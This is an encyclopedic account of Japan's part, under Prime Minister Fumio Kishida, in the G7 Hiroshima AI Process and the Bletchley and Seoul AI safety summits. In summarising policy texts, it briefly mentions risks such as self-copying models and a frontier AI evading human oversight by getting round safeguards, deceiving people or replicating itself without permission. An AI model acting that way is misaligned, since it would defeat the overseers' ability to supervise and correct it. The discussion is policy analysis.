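# Fumio Kishida and Japan at the Bletchley and Seoul AI Summits

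## Kishida and the Hiroshima AI Process before the first summit

Fumio Kishida was prime minister of Japan from October 2021 to October 2024. During his term, governments held the first two international summits on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Kishida used both to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort by the Group of Seven (G7) to agree on international principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The G7's members are seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. Japan held the group's rotating one-year chair in 2023, which gave Kishida a large say over its agenda just as governments were working out what to do about ChatGPT.

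### Why Kishida's government took up generative AI

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a generative AI program, in November 2022. Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request after training on very large amounts of material. By April 2023 Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and other European countries were considering similar steps.

Japan's government was more welcoming. On 10 April Kishida received Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in Tokyo. The chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said the two had discussed the technology's merits and risks, including privacy and copyright infringement, according to Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023). Matsuno added that the government might use such tools to reduce civil servants' workload once it had addressed concerns about data breaches.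 Altman gave a similar account in the Taipei Times (2023), saying they had discussed the technology's potential and how to mitigate the downsides, and that OpenAI was looking at opening a Japanese office. At the ruling party's headquarters, Altman also said he hoped Japan would help make the rules.

Seiji Kihara, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on the meeting and explained it to supporters in a newsletter that June, *Ｇ７広島サミットを終えて* ("After the G7 Hiroshima Summit"). Kihara (2023) wrote that Kishida had wanted to hear from a developer directly and had done so before the other G7 leaders. He argued that Japan had to move fast because countries were racing to build and use AI, and that the rules had to be international because AI crosses borders. He added that nobody can stop technological innovation, so the task is to use it well. A politician's newsletter is hardly a neutral record,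 but these reasons fit what the government did next.

On 9 May Kishida met a group of young AI specialists. One of them, Takahiro Anno, spoke in an imitation of Kishida's voice, using a deepfake program that had needed two hours of training, as Sim (2023) reported in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. Kishida announced the same day that he would set up an AI Strategy Council of experts and officials, and told his guests that much would depend on whether the government could keep up with the speed of the field, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). At the council's first meeting two days later, he said that Japan, as G7 chair, had to lead in "promoting common understanding and establishing rules", in remarks carried by the news platform Nordot.

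### From Hiroshima to Kyoto, May to October 2023

The G7's digital ministers had already endorsed "responsible AI" and five broad principles for new technologies when they met at Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. The Washington Post listed the principles as the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and making use of opportunities for innovation.

The leaders took up the subject on 19 May at their summit in Hiroshima, the city Kishida represented in parliament. They discussed it over a working lunch of about eighty minutes that also covered the world economy and trade, according to the official summary in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). In their communiqué the next day, they told ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process", a working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year. It was to cooperate with the Organisation for Economic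 Co-operation and Development (OECD), which already had a set of AI principles, and the Global Partnership on AI, a public-private body. The topics the leaders suggested included governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not weapons or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

In the communiqué, the leaders also accepted that "approaches and policy instruments" might vary among members, an allowance that shaped what followed. They had to accept this because the European Union was preparing a law on AI, while Japan's government, as Gulf News reported from the summit, tended to prefer softer guidelines. Hiroki Habuka, a specialist in AI regulation, gave the paper the usual argument for Japan's preference, which is that governments need hard law for major problems, but a law that is too detailed cannot keep pace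 with the technology. Habuka also expected an international standard to be difficult, since even G7 countries differ over which values are appropriate. A voluntary text was probably the most that such a group could agree on within months.

Kishida assigned Hideki Murai, one of his special advisers, to coordinate Japan's ministries. An aide recalled Kishida saying that AI's risks called for a "guard rail", according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023). In August, he attended a University of Tokyo lecture on generative AI during his summer holiday. In a survey the Japanese government conducted during the negotiations, the G7 countries' top worries were false information and the manipulation of public opinion.

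On 7 September 2023 the G7 digital ministers met by video for an hour to review progress. In their statement, they committed to writing guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and said they would aim for wider principles, covering everyone who builds or uses it, by the end of the year. They started with developers because they considered the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They attached ten draft principles, including safety measures before release and watermarks on AI-made content, and left copyright and data protection for further discussion.

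A month later, on 9 October, Kishida made the case in public at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-sponsored conference held that year in Kyoto. The speech, printed in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023), is a good guide to his thinking before Bletchley, and more of it concerns AI's promise than its dangers. Kishida compared generative AI to the Internet, spoke of new drugs and medical treatments, and announced that a coming economic package would fund computing services and help small firms adopt AI. As examples of risks, he gave "sophisticated fake images and disinformation", and he suggested addressing them with technology that lets people confirm who originated information. He promised rules that would let the international community, including the Global South, enjoy the benefits of safe AI, and said that the G7 would have its texts for developers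 ready for an online leaders' meeting that autumn.

### The package of 30 October 2023

On 30 October, the G7 published a short leaders' statement, the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. Japan's Cabinet Office was still consulting the public on the draft principles. The consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so comments submitted in its last six days could at most influence later versions.

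In their statement of 30 October 2023, Kishida and the other G7 leaders welcomed two longer texts, the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. They also called on developers to commit to the Code and told ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains the ten September principles, somewhat reworded, and adds an eleventh on training data, personal data and intellectual property. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings, with more instructions under each. Both apply to "advanced AI systems", by which the G7 meant the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many different purposes) and generative AI systems. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for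 "advanced".

Testing takes up the most room in the Code. Developers should look for risks before release and at several other points in a system's life, using independent outsiders as well as their own staff. One method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system do harm. The G7 listed seven kinds of risk for them to consider:

- help with making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
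- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community

For instance, a company with a new chatbot might hire biologists to try to get it to explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. If they got further with the chatbot than without it, the company should address this before release. Developers should avoid "unreasonable risks", but the Code sets no threshold for them, so the company decides how much help is too much and what to do about it.

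This list goes well beyond the topics the leaders had suggested in May and the fake images Kishida had raised in his Kyoto speech. Earlier American commitments may partly explain its breadth. Inflection AI, an American developer that backed the Code on the day it came out, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code built on existing commitments such as those made at the White House in July 2023. If so, some of the companies had already accepted much of what the G7 was asking for.

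After release, developers should keep watching for misuse and for weaknesses that testing missed. The G7 suggested bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report them.

Several of the actions concern disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, detailing its safety evaluations, red-teaming results, likely effects on matters such as privacy and fairness, and performance limits. A hospital considering a model to summarise patients' notes could then check where the model tends to fail. Developers should also publish their risk management policies, and share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with one another, governments and researchers.

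The main security concern is theft or leakage of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, because anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Developers should therefore store the weights in a secure environment, limit who can access them and watch for threats from their own staff.

The action on content labelling comes closest to what Kishida had asked for in Kyoto. Where technically feasible, companies should attach data to pictures made with their systems that identifies the service or model used, but not the person who requested the picture. They should also try to offer a tool that lets anyone check whether a piece of content came from their system. The other actions cover research on reducing risks, the use of AI against problems such as climate change, technical standards and training data. On training data, the G7 only "encouraged" developers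 to put safeguards in place for copyright-protected material. Copyright had been on the leaders' list of topics since May.

The G7 described the Code as "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop AI, whether companies, universities or public bodies. It gives states almost no new obligations. Governments must respect human rights law, as they already had to, and each may implement the Code in its own way. Under the strictest rule, developers should not build or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, but the G7 named nobody to judge whether a system does so. The governments' only new promise was to develop proposals for monitoring, which later led to a scheme under which companies report on their own conduct.

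Official descriptions have sometimes made the Code sound stricter than it is. In an English-language article on the Process, the Government of Japan presented it as a list of actions that developers "must abide by". Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the AI Strategy Council, gave a fairer defence in the same article. He thought it a real achievement to have agreed so quickly on a text with some specific content. The Code's list of risks for testers to consider supports his point about specific content.

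### The December framework and the British summit

The G7's digital ministers completed the work on 1 December 2023, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. The result was the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four parts, set out in the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
- the Guiding Principles, now extended from developers to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, with a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use
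- the Code of Conduct
- joint projects, such as an international competition for ideas to counter disinformation

The ministers called this "the first successful international framework" of its kind. Calling it successful was premature, because they had not yet worked out how to check whether companies were following the Code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, more modestly describes it as the first policy package that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on. The ministers also planned to win support from governments outside the G7, and in May 2024 Kishida launched a Friends Group of supporting countries for that purpose.

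The British summit on frontier AI fell between the October package and the December framework. The G7 leaders ended their October statement by saying that they looked forward to the summit, which opened two days later, with Kishida due to speak by video link. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. In late 2023 these were chiefly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

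The G7's term "advanced AI systems" covers those models and others. The British officials left the image generator DALL·E 3 out of their paper because its range of tasks was too narrow. Kishida had warned the Kyoto audience about fake images three weeks before the summit, and such programs were a main concern for him.

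## Japan at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site north-west of London. About 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Japan sent a junior minister, Takuo Komori, and Kishida joined by video on the second day.

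### Komori's part and the first day's discussions

Komori was parliamentary vice-minister at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, two ranks below the minister. According to the ministry's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), he attended the ministerial meeting, which covered frontier AI risks, future cooperation and AI's opportunities. The ministry did not specify the day. Komori told the meeting about VoiceTra, a speech translation app from a Japanese public research institute, as a step towards a society without language barriers. Like much of Kishida's Kyoto speech, the remarks the ministry reported were about what AI can do for people, and they included nothing about risks.

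Komori also held bilateral talks with two British ministers, Michelle Donelan and Viscount Camrose, as well as Adolfo Urso of Italy, Ed Husic of Australia and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for digital policy. The subjects included the next steps for the Hiroshima AI Process. Britain, Italy and the United States had endorsed the Code of Conduct two days before the summit opened, and Italy was about to take over the G7 chair, so Komori had little need to persuade anyone except perhaps Husic.

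The first day consisted mainly of eight roundtables. The chairs' reports in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) show that a Singaporean minister and a Chinese scientist each chaired one, but no Japanese participant did. At the roundtable on misuse, participants judged that GPT-4 and similar systems already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons.

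Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion on losing control of AI. Her group thought existing systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. But it found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and suggested that restrictions on some development, or even a pause, might be suitable. Kishida's speech in Kyoto had dealt with a very different concern, fake images.

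### The Bletchley Declaration

Japan, 27 other countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. The other countries included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The signatories defined frontier AI slightly more broadly than the British discussion paper had. Besides general-purpose models, they included specialised systems whose harmful capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models. A program that could only design proteins might therefore count.

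The Bletchley Declaration describes two ways in which frontier AI could cause serious harm. People could misuse it deliberately, or developers could fail to make it act as they intended, which the Declaration calls "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. Its best-known sentence refers to a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but the Declaration does not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such harm is. It also lists more familiar problems, including bias, threats to privacy and deceptive content.

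The signatories resolved to identify their shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies according to the level of risk. These could include ways of measuring and testing what models can do, more openness from developers, and expertise within government. The signatories also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

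The Bletchley Declaration did not oblige Japan to pass a law. The signatories accepted that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", much as the G7 leaders had in May. They also favoured "pro-innovation and proportionate" governance, which suited the Japanese government's preference for guidelines. Japan's most practical task was probably to build public-sector expertise in testing, but the Declaration set no budget or deadline for that. Japan founded its own AI safety institute in February 2024.

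The Declaration does not name the Hiroshima AI Process. The closest it comes is a sentence noting the relevance of cooperation, "where appropriate", on common principles and codes of conduct. The UK government, which chaired the summit, gave Kishida's government a clearer endorsement in its summary. It reported that the UK and other countries had welcomed the Process, and that participants expected the Guiding Principles and the Code to become a baseline for leading developers. However, the summary was the chair's own account, and it also mentioned many other schemes, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

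### Kishida's address on 2 November

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official notice from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, is a single sentence recording that Kishida attended online from his office. No full official text of his remarks appears to be public.

Kishida referred to the G7 statement of 30 October and announced a plan to complete the Comprehensive Policy Framework and an accompanying work plan by the end of the year, according to political scientist Naoko Eto's article *How AI fits into China’s raft of global initiatives* (Institute of Geoeconomics, also carried by The Japan Times). He added that he wanted to work closely with efforts such as the summit to create rules that would benefit the international community as a whole, according to the Government of Japan.

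Little of this was new, since the G7 leaders had set the same deadline in their statement three days earlier. Neither paraphrase mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. Kishida may have discussed them, since each paraphrase is only a sentence long, but people in Tokyo evidently thought the Hiroshima AI Process was the part worth reporting.

The foreign and internal affairs ministries also presented the summit as an audience for the G7's work in a briefing of 7 November. They wrote the briefing to explain the G7 statement, and Japan's Cabinet Office published it. In a closing note, the ministries recorded that Kishida had spoken about the Hiroshima AI Process at the summit's leaders' session "as part of outreach" (アウトリーチの一環として). A briefing about the G7 statement would be expected to take that angle, but the note is still the plainest official description of what Kishida was doing at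 Bletchley.

Outreach here meant consulting governments, academics, civil society and companies beyond the G7, including in developing and emerging economies, as the G7 leaders had told ministers to do in their October statement. Kishida's audience was not ideal for this. Ten governments and the EU backed the safety testing statement from the leaders' meeting on 2 November, and seven of the ten were G7 members. The others were Australia, Singapore and South Korea, all rich countries. Kishida probably addressed that meeting, in which case he was mostly speaking to governments that had already endorsed the Code. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had sent delegations to Bletchley, but Komori's ministry listed no bilateral talks with any of them.

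The companies at the summit were a better audience for the G7's Code of Conduct, which was meant for developers like them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all backed the summit's statement on safety testing.

Other leaders also stayed away from Bletchley, so Kishida's absence was not a snub. Giorgia Meloni of Italy came in person, but the United States sent its vice-president, Kamala Harris, and France and Germany sent ministers, according to The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023). Kishida took part by video, which left Komori to hold informal conversations in person.

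### The safety testing statement

The leaders' session produced a separate statement on testing the next generation of models. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair recorded the views of the ten governments, the EU and ten companies. China did not take part. Eight of the companies were American, and the other two were Google DeepMind, based in London, and Mistral AI, which was French. Sony attended the summit, but no Japanese company backed the statement.

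The participants agreed that developers should devise and run safety tests. Governments, for their part, recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". These tests should look for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society, and should take place both before and after release. Governments would also plan to:

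- invest in their own ability to test models, "depending on their circumstances"
- share test results with countries where a model will be in use, if they can do so safely and appropriately
- exchange staff and work towards common methods and standards

The words "developed within their countries" put the main responsibility on the governments of the countries where the leading developers work. In late 2023 that chiefly meant the United States, with Britain and France some way behind. Judging by the list of companies, Japan had no developer to which this part of the statement clearly applied, though it would have applied if a Japanese company had built a model that matched the best of the day.

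The statement affected Japan mainly as a country where people used other countries' models. If OpenAI had been about to release a more powerful version of ChatGPT, the American government would have arranged outside testing under the statement. Japan could have hoped to receive the results, but only if the Americans considered sharing them safe and appropriate. The participants left governments free to protect their citizens from models released in their countries, so Japan could still have acted against a dangerous model, but it had no promise of access before release.

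This gave Japan a practical reason to build its own expertise. A government with no specialists would find it hard to judge another country's test results, let alone help write the common standards.

The UK government overstated the outcome in its chair's summary, writing that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the statement itself, governments only recognised a role in testing and made plans, and nobody specified what would happen if a company refused to cooperate.

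### The scientific report

Participants also agreed on 2 November to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group writing it. A panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise the writers, so Japan could expect a seat, although the UK named no panel members in its summary.

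The report had a narrower purpose than the other texts. It was meant to establish what researchers knew and where they disagreed, so that governments could debate policy from the same evidence. The roundtable on loss of control had shown the need for this, since its participants could neither demonstrate nor rule out an existential threat.

### How the Declaration differed from the Code

Japan had now backed two international texts on advanced AI within three days. They overlap in places, but they have different uses.

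| | Code of Conduct, 30 October | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed by | The G7 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Who should act | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Mainly governments, with a general appeal to developers |
| Risks in both texts | Biological and cyber threats, disinformation, bias, privacy | The same |
| Different emphasis | Chemical and nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, self-copying models, threats to democratic values | "Catastrophic" harm, and loss of control in general |

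The Code gives companies far more guidance than the Declaration on what to do before releasing a model. In the Declaration, governments told developers that they had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but gave few details. However, only the Declaration gives governments a joint agenda, and Japan could support both documents without contradicting itself.

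The most obvious difference between the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 leaders' October statement is that China signed the declaration. The G7 leaders had spoken of protecting "the rule of law and democratic values". The Bletchley Declaration referred to human rights and fundamental freedoms but not to democracy, which probably made it easier for China and some other countries to sign.

Inviting China had been controversial in Britain. Eto recounted for the Institute of Geoeconomics that Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Sunak to reconsider because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Eto thought other countries needed to bring China into an international framework, and that they might manage to share rules with it on matters such as watermarks for AI-made images. This was one Japanese scholar's opinion, not the government's, but it suggests that the Code's action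 on labelling content might have found support outside the G7.

### Was there any substance?

Some observers thought the summit had achieved very little. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quoted Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expected the Declaration to have no real effect on how governments regulate AI. She saw more substance in the EU's planned AI law, a new American executive order and the G7's Guiding Principles and Code.

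For Japan this was a backhanded compliment. Bennett was right that the Code is much more detailed than the Declaration, but the Code is voluntary, so it is not clear that it affects regulation either. According to the chair's summary, several participants at Bletchley suggested that governments would eventually have to put voluntary promises on a legal footing.

The testing plan drew criticism too. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, or whether governments would get the models' weights or only be able to query them. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had captured the whole conversation, although she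 welcomed the attention to nearer-term harms.

Sunak replied that the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", the Daily Herald reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. That is hard to believe, since no government had accepted a binding duty. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture and has warned loudly of existential risks from AI, made a better case to Perrigo. He expected a summit to lay the groundwork for policy rather than make it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, similarly found a lot of talk and not much action in *On the UK Summit*, but thought the result was clearly better than having no summit.

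Leahy's defence depends on what governments did next. Bletchley at least gave them a scientific report to work on and another meeting to prepare for. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that South Korea had agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France to host a full one after that.

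## Japan at the Seoul summit, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Less than three weeks earlier, in Paris, Kishida had launched a group of countries willing to support the Hiroshima AI Process, most of them outside the G7. He told the other leaders about it in his message to the summit.

### The Friends Group

Japan chaired the OECD's yearly ministerial meeting in 2024, sixty years after joining the organisation, and Kishida gave the keynote address on 2 May. He wanted the OECD to move closer to Southeast Asia and other emerging regions, and to work alongside them as they develop rather than impose its values on them, according to Jiji Press' *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え* (2024).

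Kishida launched the Friends Group at a side event the same morning. *Towards Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (Kishida, 2024) begins with healthcare and climate change, where he expected AI to help in ways that were once unthinkable. He then turned to "the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation", the only risk he named. He promised Japanese support for technology that verifies who originated a piece of content, as he had suggested in Kyoto, and a centre in Tokyo for the Global Partnership on AI.

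The group started with 49 members (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024). Kishida had talked about the Global South since Kyoto, but the EU and its 27 member states made up more than half of the group. All 38 OECD members except Israel and Switzerland joined. The few members from outside the EU and the OECD included India, Singapore, Thailand, Laos, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates. Neither China nor any African country joined. Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had all been at Bletchley but were not members.

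This has changed somewhat since. The group had 66 members by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia and Peru were among those that sent ministers to its meeting that month, and Brazil attended as an observer.

Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little. Kishida called it "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the Process, and said its members would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. He set no deadline and asked for no progress reports. A country like Laos probably had no company building advanced AI, so it could do little with the Code, which was written for developers. It could still use the Guiding Principles, which the G7 had extended to everyone who uses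 AI. The Australian government called the framework "a voluntary set of principles" in *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), and hoped the group would bring in more voices from the Indo-Pacific.

### The case for widening the rules first

David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI* that Japan wanted to influence how countries regulate AI, but that its approach would be "to nudge countries, not judge countries". He considered the Hiroshima effort rather incremental and doubted that it could produce more than high-level principles "with limited value".

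In the Paris speech, Kishida answered that AI affects all of humanity, so many countries need a common understanding of how to develop and use it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa gave a fuller defence that month in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argued that a voluntary code can have practical effects because companies may follow it if they expect a law later, businesses can refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. For example, if a bank buys a language model and writes the Code's testing requirements into the contract, the supplier owes the bank those tests even though no government has required them.

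Legislators can also borrow from the Code. If several countries do, their laws will be easier to reconcile and companies will not have to prove the same thing again under each country's rules. There is some evidence that legislators had begun to borrow from it. In CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, published in March 2024, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote that members of the European Parliament had told the think tank that the Code directly inspired some sections of the EU's AI Act. The Japanese government paid for that paper and the lawmakers are anonymous, so it is not the strongest evidence. But if the lawmakers were right, Boling's phrase "limited value" was too harsh.

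Part of Boling's complaint nevertheless appears in both CSIS papers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the Code was not specific enough to be useful as practical guidance. Allen and Adamson found its principles too vague for developers to commit to or implement. They wanted the G7 to spend 2024 making the Code more precise and designing a way to monitor it through the OECD. They also wanted to gain support from more OECD countries before seeking it elsewhere.

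Kishida widened it before the G7 had done either of those things. This was defensible, since a stricter text would probably have attracted fewer governments. The drawback was that the count of 49 members reflected how many governments were sympathetic, but not whether any company was following the Code.

### Kishida's message to the leaders

The Seoul summit's leaders' session took place online on the evening of 21 May, Japanese time, and lasted a little over an hour and a half. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired it with Sunak. Kishida sent a recorded video, so his part was smaller than at Bletchley, where he had joined by video link. In *AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, Kishida (2024) said he regretted that he could not take part in real time, but gave no reason.

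In his Seoul message, Kishida again gave disinformation as his only example of risk. At the Summit for Democracy in March, also hosted by South Korea, he had warned that deepfake videos and faked voices interfere with people's political choices, Arab News Japan reported. He did not mention weapons or loss of control in the Seoul message or in his earlier speeches in Kyoto and Paris.

Kishida next discussed the Hiroshima AI Process. In the government's English translation, he credited it with "contributing to the reduction in the specific risks posed by AI". In the Japanese original, he said only that it had been working to reduce specific risks. The Japanese wording is easier to defend, because nobody was yet checking what companies did under the Code.

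He then told the leaders that the Friends Group included "all those who are represented here in today's session". Every government that took part is on the group's membership list, so he was addressing governments that already supported him.

In his message, Kishida called the summit's initiatives and the Hiroshima AI Process "complementary", and said that deeper international discussion of AI safety was "essential" to getting developers to implement the Code. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that the Code calls for companies to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons without specifying how to run the tests or what result should worry them. If governments agreed on a good test, companies could run it and outsiders could judge the results.

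Kishida mentioned two of Japan's own measures, the AI Guidelines for Business, published in April, and Japan AISI, the country's new AI safety institute. He said Japan would work with other countries on "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies", meaning tests whose results countries can compare. He finished by declaring Japan's support for the summit's objectives.

The summit produced four texts. Only one of them mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, and none mentions disinformation by name.

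| Text | Agreed by | Japan's position | Hiroshima AI Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Ten governments and the EU | Signed | Supports the Code, acknowledges the Friends Group |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same ten and the EU | Signed | Not mentioned |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | No Japanese company signed | Not mentioned |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Not mentioned |

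### The leaders' two texts

The Seoul Declaration gave Kishida more than he got at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders said they would continue to focus on "supporting the operationalisation" of the Code, meaning getting developers to put it into practice. This is close to what Kishida had asked for.

The leaders were less enthusiastic about the Friends Group. In the careful language of diplomacy, they "acknowledge" it but "welcome" the OECD's updated AI principles and a resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly had just adopted by consensus.

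The same ten governments and the EU backed both the Seoul Declaration and the safety testing statement of November 2023. The three from outside the G7 (Australia, Singapore and South Korea) had joined the Friends Group nineteen days before the Declaration. Australia signed the Declaration but did not attend the leaders' session, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*.

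Because China was not in this smaller group, the leaders could also call for AI cooperation that would "protect and promote democratic values", which the Bletchley signatories had left out. The rest of the Declaration calls for little that Japan was not already doing. The signatories support one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, favour policies proportionate to risk, and treat innovation and inclusivity as goals as important as safety.

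The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the Declaration, covers the science of AI safety. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders listed steps they might take:

- sharing information about what particular models can do and where they fail
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging tests and data sets, or creating them together
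- setting up shared technical resources for research

The leaders also expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The British government announced this more boldly in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, which named Japan, the United States and Singapore as countries that had followed Britain in founding an institute. In the Statement, the leaders gave no launch date and said they would share information about models only "as appropriate".

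This was still a better fit for Japan than the safety testing statement, which had left it mostly waiting for other countries' results, because a country can help design a test without having a leading AI company. For example, British and Japanese testers might ask a model for dangerous help in their own languages and get different answers. They would then need a common method to find out whether the model's safeguards are weaker in Japanese or one team asked better questions, and Japanese testers would be useful in designing that method.

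### Nishida and the ministers' statement

The ministers met in person in Seoul on 22 May. Shoji Nishida attended for Japan, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024). He held the same junior post Komori had held at the time of the Bletchley summit.

In the session on safety, Nishida introduced Japan AISI and said it would work with foreign partners on an interoperable standard for assessing AI risks. This was a clear change of subject from Komori's reported remarks at Bletchley, which were about a translation app. Nishida also told the ministers about the Friends Group. A second session, on sustainability and resilience, covered energy, jobs and the mass production of false information, and came closest to Kishida's main worry.

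The ministers adopted a statement that covered dangerous capabilities in much more detail than either of the leaders' texts. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) identifies two kinds of capability that could pose "severe risks". A frontier model might give non-state actors, such as terrorists, meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

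One day after Kishida named only disinformation as a risk, Japan signed a text about AI systems that people might be unable to supervise. The G7's Code already listed weapons and self-copying models as risks. The text added the risk of AI deceiving people to escape control, which was very different from the fake images and disinformation that Kishida kept returning to.

The ministers also agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe if nobody took steps to reduce them. One threshold might be a chatbot's ability to guide someone with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous pathogen. Testers could then measure how close a new model comes to that point. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, but did not say what a government should do when a model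 crosses a threshold.

The ministers recognised two roles for governments that affected Japan differently. The first was an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", which again applied mainly to the United States and a few others. The second was setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, covering deployment and use as well as development. This role applied to Japan too, because many people there used frontier AI. Japan could fulfil it with guidelines, since the ministers did not specify a law.

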